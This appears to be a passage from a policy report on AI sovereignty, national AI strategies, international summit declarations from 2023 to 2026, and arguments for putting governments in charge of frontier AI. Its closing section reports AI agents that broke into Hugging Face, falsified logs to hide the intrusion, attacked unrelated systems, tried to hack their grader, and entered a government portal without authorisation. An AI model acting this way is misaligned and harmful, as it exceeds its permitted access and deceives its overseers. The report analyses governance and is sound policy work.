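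The institute did not make concentration of power a headline subject under either name. A testing institute could hardly do so, because testing a model does not show how many rivals its developer has or who can switch the model off. British officials instead address dependence in their plans for compute. Chatham House describes three tiers of compute, which are machines the state owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and machines provided by foreign partners. It considers a fully domestic system economically and practically unrealistic for Britain.

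### Dependence and the idea of sovereign AI

Governments that buy their AI from abroad show their fear of dependence most clearly in their spending. India's government wants AI for health care, farming and the country's many languages, according to Chatham House. It already runs Aadhaar, a digital identity system, and does not want to rely on foreign suppliers for the next layer of public services. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, pays for shared computing and for Indian firms to train models in Indian languages. Brazil's 2024 AI plan sets aside about 23 billion reais over four years, partly for a supercomputer and for models trained in Portuguese.

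African governments have less money for this. The African Union's continental strategy, also from 2024, calls for African data, skills and computing infrastructure. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reports that Kenya's national strategy lists as challenges the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", in which foreign firms take local data and keep most of the value.

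The remedy is usually called sovereign AI. Governments use the term for anything from a national data centre to a chatbot in a local language, but the basic aim is to be able to run and change an AI system without another government's permission. One reason is the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, even when it is stored abroad. South Korea's plans are the most ambitious. Chatham House reports that the country announced 75 billion dollars of investment in June 2025, and that its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part under foreign control.

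Critics object that sovereign AI may only move the dependence elsewhere. A ministry in Nairobi that retrains an open-weight model in Swahili still needs chips to run it, and those probably come from NVIDIA. If it rents the chips from an American cloud company, the CLOUD Act and the company's terms apply again. A domestically hosted model may also need software tools and updates from abroad, according to *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on AI sovereignty.

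A government may also have the legal right to change cloud providers but be unable to do so in practice. Tran describes what leaving a provider involves for an essential public service. Engineers may have to rewrite applications for a different interface, move large datasets, replace the systems that check users' identities, and repeat the work of adapting the model. Staff then have to learn the new system, and the service has to keep running throughout.

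The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that technology firms now sell what it calls "sovereignty as a service" to governments worried about dependence. These local clouds and bundles of hardware look like independence but deepen reliance on the seller. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI models, for example, have the slogan "built by Indonesians for Indonesians" but came out of a partnership that included NVIDIA. The institute counts only 32 countries with data centres built for AI, so most governments will not have even a local cloud soon.

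The institute advises leaders to give up on self-sufficiency, secure access to the best foreign models, and become indispensable in some part of the supply chain. It is probably right that self-sufficiency would cost a small country too much. But the advice also suits companies that sell access, and the institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, a founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. Access can also come with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates obtained advanced American computing by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China.

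The objection leaves out how much the risk of dependence varies with how quickly a supplier can use its power. Anthropic switched off Mythos for every customer at once. Chips that a country has already bought and installed keep working if the seller's government turns hostile, and only become a problem years later, when they wear out or fall behind newer ones. A state that owns its chips and runs downloaded weights therefore risks a slow decline instead of a sudden loss, which gives it time to find another supplier. A rented local cloud offers much less of that protection.

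Sovereign AI can reduce one country's dependence on another, but it can also worsen the concentration of political power at home. Chatham House warns that governments could use it for automated repression and surveillance. A foreign developer can refuse to help with mass surveillance, as Anthropic did in Washington, though the refusal may not achieve much. A national company that depends on state funding would find it harder to refuse.

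### What 56 strategies emphasise

Commentators often sort countries into an American model of innovation, a European model of regulation and a Chinese model of state control. Antoine and Chalmers tested this division in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), using the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The scores depend on what each passage is about, so two governments can score similarly even if they use different words. They then grouped countries with similar profiles, which produced four clusters.

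| Cluster, with the authors' label | Some of the members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Australia, Denmark, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Colombia, Ethiopia, Bangladesh |
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia, Greece, Argentina, Peru |
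| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

The three-model map fits these governments poorly. India and Japan have strategies that resemble China's, though both are wary of China, and the EU's members are spread across all four clusters. In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) used a different method, a close reading of 25 strategies from countries at different income levels, and found that a pro-innovation approach dominates, with the state helping industry. The two results are compatible if governments share a broad aim but combine it with different priorities.

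Neither study measures how governments weigh misuse against concentration of power, because neither has a theme for either danger. A government may write about national data centres because it fears dependence or simply because it wants growth. This may be why Brazil, which plans to have its own supercomputer, and the United States, whose government wants Brazil to buy American products, were grouped in the same cluster.

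A country's score also depends on which document represents it. Antoine and Chalmers used the American Action Plan of 2025 and say that the White House's recommendations of March 2026 would put the United States in a different place on their map. Their two summary measures also overlap. One sets ethics and regulation against growth and innovation, while the other combines growth and innovation with public services and data. More growth language therefore changes a text's score on both measures. The clusters, which are based on all eight themes, do not have this problem.

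The larger gap is between what a strategy says and what the state does. The Emirates' strategy touches only lightly on all eight themes, yet Abu Dhabi is to host a one-gigawatt data-centre cluster for OpenAI's Stargate project. Denmark and France are in different clusters, but companies in both must obey the same AI Act, and a Danish official may leave regulation out of a national strategy because the EU has already dealt with it. Scoring can show what a government wants readers to notice and what it leaves out, but not budgets, enforcement or whether the ministry still follows the plan. Tran similarly argues that ethical language alone is no evidence that the people affected can influence a decision.

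### African strategies and speeches

Iluobe and Selvan looked for the two risks, so their study came closer to covering them. They read national strategies from thirteen African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026. They graded each strategy on its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the depth of its implementation plans. They separated near-term risks, such as disinformation and biased algorithms, from "structural" ones, including concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology.

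All thirteen national strategies received a high grade for development. Only Nigeria and Morocco received a high grade for safety, and six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, received a low one. Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risks. Governments that discussed safety focused on near-term risks. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained discussion of power concentration or dependence in any of the strategies.

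That finding fits poorly with the idea that dependence is these governments' main fear. Kenya's complaint about "data colonialism" and its worry about platforms are both about dependence, so the finding may partly reflect how readers classify such phrases. African officials may also treat dependence mostly as a development problem, to be solved with data centres and training, and seldom as a danger that calls for safeguards. Two readers assigned the grades, and the paper reports no check on whether others would agree.

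Comparing strategies with speeches reveals more. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-to-high grade for safety, while its leaders' speeches received a low one. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Consultants and civil servants often write strategies with foreign readers in mind, so a speech may better indicate what a leader will spend money on. But Iluobe and Selvan collected only statements centrally about AI, which politicians often make at launches and investment events, where few of them dwell on danger.

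One explanation is that a government short of electricity and doctors has more urgent needs than AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan partly agree but argue that disinformation and the misuse of surveillance already do harm in Africa, and that contracts signed now will be hard to undo. This is especially true of contracts that make a government dependent on a single foreign supplier.

### How experts rank the two dangers

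Experts on AI risk rate the two dangers as about equally serious. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 of them in 37 countries, in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers.

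For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). An expert who gave the levels 10, 15, 25, 30 and 20 points, for example, would expect an average severity of 3.35 and a 20% chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and once assuming that they would take practical, affordable measures.

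| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards (95% interval) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| Chance of catastrophe with practical measures | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three worries | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The intervals are wide, so the small gaps mean little. Concentration's high rank is more notable, because most national strategies treat it briefly or only as a fault of rival powers. But the two categories do not exactly match misuse and concentration. "Weapons and cyberattacks" leaves out fraud and disinformation campaigns. "Power centralisation" includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert worried about inequality could have rated it highly without fearing dictatorship.

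The percentages deserve less weight than the ranking. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be more alarmed than others, and as few as 34 people rated some of the risks. Some experts nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The scale may also understate the severity of concentration of power. Saeri and colleagues placed permanent authoritarian rule alongside a million deaths, but concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million.

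Because 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, the study shows little about how people in India or Kenya would rank the two dangers. The experts assigned the highest responsibility for most of the risks to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models. But the questionnaire defined responsibility as a mixture of duty, ability and role in causing the harm, so a high score could mean that governments ought to prevent a danger or that they help to create it.

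## What governments have said together, from Bletchley to Bridgetown

The experts in that survey worried about the two dangers roughly equally, but governments have usually said more about misuse in their joint statements. A common explanation is that misuse is easy to condemn because the misusers are criminals, terrorists or some other state, so none of the signatories has to change anything. Concentration of power is more awkward to address, because the countries and companies that hold the power are often the ones whose signatures the hosts most want. The joint statements since 2023 partly fit this explanation, with some clear exceptions.

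### The texts of 2023 and 2024

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories saw substantial risks in "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not specify who might misuse AI, so each government could assume that the concern was about others.

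They wrote nothing about concentration of power. The closest passage was about "bridging the digital divide" and helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. That is a different problem, because a country can narrow the divide by buying access to foreign models without gaining any more control over AI.

The omission is probably due partly to Britain calling the summit to discuss the safety of frontier models, which gave governments little opportunity to discuss market power. The commitments were also mild. The signatories agreed to study the risks, build "respective risk-based policies" at home, support a network of researchers and meet again in 2024.

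That next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which is mostly about reconciling safety with innovation and inclusion. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a more specific statement, warning that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself, and that models could help "non-state actors" make or use chemical or biological weapons. In this second warning, governments came closest to defining misuse as something only others do, although states have run the largest chemical and biological weapons programmes in history. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign.

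The ministers also wanted proposals by the Paris summit of February 2025 on the thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds. In September 2026 another group of leaders still referred to capability thresholds without setting any.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, raised the concentration of power in Seoul. In remarks reprinted in the Daily Tribune's *AI rules, safety, guardrails needed* (2024), he warned of a future in which "the power of AI is controlled by a few people". The leaders and ministers did not take up the warning in their own texts. Guterres had no AI companies to protect and could give a speech without anyone else's agreement.

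In March and July of that year, the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI, both without a vote, so no government had to sign or refuse. In the March resolution, which the United States drafted, governments warned of accidents and "malicious actors". But they also called on all member states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. That request would cover a good deal of governments' own mass surveillance, but it is weak because each state judges its own systems and military systems are exempt.

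China drafted the July resolution, which is about helping poorer countries build AI capacity. It calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese officials use similar language when they object to American chip controls, but this wording was general enough for the United States to support.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, again without a vote. In it, governments recognised a need to address "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power", which is much plainer language than anything from Bletchley or Seoul. They also committed to keeping their laws on surveillance and encryption in line with international law. Russia had tried at the last moment to add a clause against UN interference in states' domestic affairs to the Pact for the Future, the larger agreement to which the Compact is attached. The Assembly voted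 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment.

The Compact led to the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it gave nobody the job of reducing market power. A government could therefore accept the sentence on concentration without expecting consequences for its own companies.

### Who refused to sign in Paris

Market concentration appeared again in the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025. The signatories wanted innovation to thrive while "avoiding market concentration". They also wanted AI to be open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. They said little about misuse. They praised the safety work of the earlier summits and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information, but did not repeat the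 ministers' warning about weapons.

Sixty-one countries, including China, France, Germany and India, signed the Paris summit's declaration on AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* reports that Vice President Vance warned in his speech there against regulation that would hold back AI and against what he considered ideological interference in how it works. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

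Vance feared that governments would do too much, while British officials thought the text did too little about threats. Neither government gave the clause on market concentration as its reason, so the refusals are poor evidence that they objected to it.

Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, including China as well as the United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement. The declaration is mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing and data, and it relies on voluntary measures for security. American officials, who rejected global governance of AI at the same summit, could therefore endorse it without contradicting themselves. The declaration has more signatories than the Paris statement, but they committed to less. It omits both the concern about loss of control expressed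 at Bletchley and the Paris clause on market concentration.

### The call from Norway and Finland

The mood changed over the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems on several occasions. On September 21, during the General Assembly's opening weeks in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The text fits on one page and contains three requests:

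- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

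Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The signatories addressed their first request, for mandatory testing, to companies. A company can test its own models, but only a government can make testing mandatory. Most of the signatories lead governments and could propose such a law at home. They set no date for any of the three requests and no penalty for ignoring them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they also left the thresholds undefined.

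The leaders based their case on loss of control, citing AI systems that had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They did not mention criminals, terrorists or hostile states. On concentration of power, they asked only that oversight should not widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", the same concern raised at Bletchley as the digital divide.

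Twenty-two leaders signed at first. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, since two were Finnish and one was the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* reported in late October that nine more countries had joined, which makes 29 countries and the Commission. The United States and China had still not signed. Britain and France were not on the first list either, so the call began without the four countries that had hosted or dominated most of the earlier talks on frontier AI.

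Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, wrote that Singapore signed because it wants to use AI effectively and because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A small country that uses foreign models can be harmed by a fault in one of them, and it cannot inspect those models alone.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders had misdescribed the problem. He thought society was losing control of the companies that make the technology, and that the technology itself was a distraction. He told reporters, in comments carried by cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wanted governments to enforce existing European laws and hacking laws instead, with prison for executives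 and fines in the billions.

He has a good point about Europe, since von der Leyen signed a request for independent evaluation while leading the body that enforces the AI Act. His argument about hacking laws is weaker. Those laws usually require that a person meant to break in, but the summer's incidents were alarming because apparently nobody had told the agents to do so. Prosecutors would have to show that executives knew what might happen and went ahead, which is possible but slow. Legislators could make developers liable without proof of intent, but that would require a new law.

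Støre and Stubb held a follow-up meeting by video on October 28. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that 22 countries and the Commission attended, while Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, a Romanian article that draws on the Norwegian government's account, reports that leaders from 31 countries did. Experts from interested states are to continue the work.

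Wong proposed the main new idea, a pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. Participating countries would agree on categories of incident, decide what information to share, and find a secure way to exchange it. He argued against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture" and suggested that small groups of countries take on separate tasks. His model was aviation, where airlines and regulators study near misses as well as crashes. Businesses and governments that use AI would report incidents too, which matters because, as he said, most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers.

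The comparison with aviation is useful, but it also shows a weakness in Wong's pilot scheme. An international convention requires countries to investigate serious air accidents, and voluntary reports of near misses supplement that duty. Wong's scheme would be entirely voluntary, so a developer with an embarrassing incident, or a government that wanted to protect one of its companies, could stay silent.

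Romania's foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, asked at the same meeting for clear rules against misuse, especially cyberattacks and disinformation. Misuse is a different danger from the one in the text the meeting was about, which suggests governments can support the same call for different reasons.

### The Paris Call of November 9

Seven weeks after the Norwegian-Finnish call, President Macron of France brought governments and companies together to sign the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Unlike the earlier statements, it was signed by AI companies as well as states. The Canadian prime minister's office, cited in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), listed the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, along with ten companies and four civil-society organisations. The companies included Anthropic,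 OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Hugging Face, the software platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, also signed.

The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, to responsibility and accountability for everyone involved in building and using AI, and to sharing information and early warnings of problems. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) gives more detail from the French presidency. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and providing ways to interrupt their models. Evaluations should cover both malicious use and loss of control, and results that are not sensitive would go into a public directory.

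A public directory would improve on the White House accord, which lets audits stay private. But how much it reveals would depend on who decides which results are too sensitive to publish. A developer could most reasonably withhold the findings the public would most want to know about, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions.

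Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by November 23. Google, Meta and xAI, which had all signed the accord in Washington, were not on the Canadian list in November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the launch meeting but was not on that list. He offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and promised to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also took part, and stressed that states could supervise models in different ways.

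Macron has since suggested a way to give the call some force. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that companies should have to agree to its principles before they can sell in a market, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A company that ignored a moral appeal would probably respond to the threat of losing European customers. However, France cannot restrict access to the EU's single market on its own, so the condition would need European legislation, and American officials would almost certainly call it a trade barrier.

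### What Guterres proposed in Bridgetown

The UN and the government of Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on November 23. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg beforehand that recent hacking by AI models had prompted the summit. He said 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, compared with about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. He also wanted to broaden the discussion beyond frontier models, because a system that works badly in a local language or lacks safeguards can do harm wherever someone uses it.

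The organisers did not try to negotiate rules. The summit's main product was a proposal from Guterres for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*, it would contain:

- shared safety measures
- common approaches to testing
- clear safeguards and standards
- basic transparency requirements
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
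- support to help every country put these into practice

Gill described the framework as a shared reference for countries that would still make different choices. A government in Africa that adapts an open model and a government that hosts a frontier developer would use the same terms for risks and get comparable test results. They could also decide together how to handle the remaining risks, for example through insurance. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) confirms that Guterres did not want a single approach for all countries.

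The deadline is less firm than the headlines suggested. Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports that Guterres, in his address to the summit, called on states to develop the framework "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". But in the call he announced to reporters at the close, he asked member states only to "begin discussions", which a state could do by sending a diplomat to a meeting. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the date. Gill named three occasions in 2027 for taking the work further: the second Global Dialogue in New York in May, a summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 in Manchester in December.

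Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal by the two hosts, without firm promises of money. It was still unclear which states would formally support it, and there was no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres wants initial pledges of about three billion dollars for a fund to help poorer countries build AI capacity, but the declaration names no donors. His list includes no sanctions for states or companies that ignore the framework.

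In their speeches, the hosts discussed concentration of power more directly than almost any joint government text had. Guterres said that AI was driving the biggest transfer of power in human history, "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons". He also said that two countries and a limited number of companies had the capacity to turn AI into weapons. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that only governments willing to regulate could rein in that concentration.

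Yet none of the framework's six elements would reduce the concentration of power. Testing and transparency do not change who owns a model. Independent oversight might limit what the owner does with the model, depending on the powers that states give the overseers, but states have not started to discuss those powers.

Mottley was more specific. In reply to an interviewer's questions, she said that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an off switch for foreign models, which she wanted to make a condition of purchase. Like Macron, she would rely on the buyer's power to refuse. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little such power alone, but a group of Caribbean or African states that bought together would have more. A switch would help if a model misbehaved, but not if its supplier withdrew it, as happened with Mythos in June.

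### Does the explanation about outsiders hold?

The table shows which dangers governments named in each text. Bridgetown has two rows because the speeches and the proposed framework differ so much.

| Text | Misuse | Loss of control | Market concentration | Geopolitical concentration | Political concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Only as a digital divide | No |
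| Seoul, 2024, leaders and ministers | Yes, by "non-state actors" | Yes | No | Only as a divide | No |
| Two UN resolutions on civilian AI, 2024 | Yes | Only as accidents | No | Only as a divide | Indirectly, through human rights |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Mainly online abuse and disinformation | Only as a need for human oversight | Yes | In part, as "technological capacity" | Indirectly, through surveillance law |
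| Paris statement, 2025 | Barely | No | Yes | Only as a divide | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Only as general security | No | No | Only as unequal access | No |
| Norwegian-Finnish call, September 2026 | No | Yes | No | Only as unequal access | No |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not in its commitments | Not in its commitments | Not in its commitments |
| Bridgetown speeches, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |
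| Bridgetown framework, as proposed | Through testing | Through testing | No | Only as support for poorer countries | No |

The concentration of political power fits the explanation best. Governments did not plainly warn in any of these texts that a ruler could use AI to stay in power. They came closest in the 2024 UN texts, in passages on human rights and surveillance that leave each government to judge its own conduct. Any such warning would apply to some of the governments negotiating the text, and because the UN usually aims for consensus, a few objections there are often enough to remove a sentence.

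Market concentration fits the explanation less well, because governments named it in both the Compact and the Paris statement. The explanation can still cover most of those governments, including France and India, because the dominant companies are foreign to them and therefore outsiders. It doesn't cover the United States, which accepted the Compact's wording in 2024 although most of the dominant companies are American. A change of president probably explains its refusal to sign the Paris statement five months later better than the clause on market concentration does.

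Governments have not always agreed easily on misuse either. China declined to sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, even though it listed only "non-state actors" as misusers. Britain refused to sign a text in Paris, partly because it contained too little about security. The Norwegian-Finnish call, which leaders had signed by September 2026, left out misuse altogether.

Whether a government accepts a text seems to depend at least as much on what the text would require of it as on whom it blames. If blame alone mattered, the United States and China should have resisted warnings about loss of control from the start, because nearly all the developers concerned are American or Chinese. Both accepted such a warning at Bletchley, where the commitment was to study the problem and keep talking. Neither joined the Norwegian-Finnish call, which asked for mandatory tests and an institution that could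 enable verification. The United States followed the same pattern on concentration, accepting a sentence about market power in a Compact that gave nobody the means to act on it.

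## The case for putting governments in charge of powerful AI

Many people, including some who run AI companies, want governments to do much more than sign statements, but they disagree about how much control the state should take. Under regulation, companies keep their models and follow rules that the state makes and enforces. Government custody would put the state in charge of the most dangerous systems. Under a single national project, the state would take over all frontier development. The argument for all three is that companies take too many risks because other people would bear most of the damage, that only a state can provide some of the protection needed, and that voters can remove a government that does the job badly.

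### Why a company would take too much risk

A company weighing a risk has reason to count only what it could lose itself. Suppose that releasing a model early would earn its developer 20 billion dollars but carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world 10 trillion. The expected damage is 100 billion dollars, five times the gain. But if the company is worth 1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 10 billion. On average it would still profit from the release, even if a court were certain to take everything it owned after a disaster.

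For smaller disasters, the same reasoning supports something milder than state control, such as strict liability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic was then preparing a stock-market listing at more than two trillion dollars, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. A company of that size could pay for much of the damage, so a strict liability law might be enough to make it careful. Congressman Ro Khanna wants developers to face civil or criminal liability if their AI does illegal things, as The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports. Liability works less well as the possible damage grows beyond what any company could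 pay.

Competition also discourages AI companies from slowing down for safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by carrying on. In a January essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei expected the commercial race to make it harder to focus on safety and concluded that "the only solution is legislation".

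Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the UN Security Council in September that the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He still wants binding rules, so he disagrees with the companies more about who is to blame than about what to do.

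### What only a state can do

A company can protect its model weights and screen its staff, but it can't run counter-espionage operations or threaten a foreign government with retaliation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might secure a project to build superintelligence, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't check this claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period is over, but it is hard to tell whether he was right because a successful theft would probably stay secret.

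States can also force companies to disclose accidents they would rather hide. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September to set up depends on such disclosure, because a government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its major companies to report serious incidents.

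Companies cannot sign treaties, and they may need a government's help even to cooperate with each other. Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, which is meant to stop rivals from jointly limiting what they offer customers. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" for this kind of reason.

### Why elections are supposed to make this safe

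Most people affected by an AI company's decisions have no vote on who runs it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that "governments accountable to the people they serve" should shape the most important decisions, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Aschenbrenner relies more on institutions than on voters, writing that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years", as quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

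This part of the argument is weaker than the rest. It applies only to governments that can lose an election, which excludes China's, and it protects only their own citizens. Also, if Amodei is right about the next 6 to 12 months, the damage may happen before voters get a chance to object.

### Regulation, custody or a national project

Mia Mottley argued for regulation at the Bridgetown summit in November. She thought governments were already late, and dpa-AFX quotes her saying "the horse has already bolted from the stables". She demanded that laboratories pay for the damage their agents do and that governments be able to switch off the models they buy. Neither demand would require a state to own a model.

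Regulation can still be very strict. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Nobody would be allowed to build such a system, so in one respect the ban is stricter than custody, which puts the state in charge of a system that someone has built.

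State custody of dangerous models has no equally prominent advocate. *America's Superintelligence Project* comes close, since it reports growing calls for the government to help secure frontier research. A supporter could argue that only a few models need custody, so the state could guard those as it guards a weapons laboratory and leave the rest of the market alone. The Commerce Department's June order on Mythos had part of this effect, although Anthropic kept the weights. But custody depends on good testing, because the state has to recognise a dangerous model before anyone releases or steals it.

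Aschenbrenner wants the most state control. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that private companies can't safely build superintelligence because their security is weak and competition overrides their caution. He wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence" and expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. He thought milder plans, such as licences and safety standards, were well-intentioned but inadequate. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has also recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

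Dubach points out that Aschenbrenner calls himself a believer in the private sector but, three pages later, proposes what Dubach considers the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. These positions conflict less if Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is a weapon, since few libertarians want private companies to own nuclear bombs. But he also mixes a forecast that the state will take over with a recommendation that it should. Even if a takeover is inevitable, the state might handle it badly. In late 2026 American companies still owned their models, and the White House accord relied on them to check themselves.

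The argument's premises support its three versions to different degrees. The damage that companies don't pay for justifies liability and safety rules. The risk of espionage justifies state protection of the model weights, which could mean taking custody of them. Supporters of merging the companies also have to show that rules can't restrain competition between them and that one project would be safer than several.

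### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide the break-in, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. The New Indian Express adds that they sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group and tried to break into the program grading them.

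OpenAI's technical report, published in August, dates the attack to July 11–13. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until July 20.

In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-data portal and reached files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke about the breach to reporters in New York on September 23, about three months later, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Those dates don't show how much of the delay was OpenAI's and how much was the government's. A law could at least set a deadline for the company to tell officials, and it could also set one for officials to tell the public.

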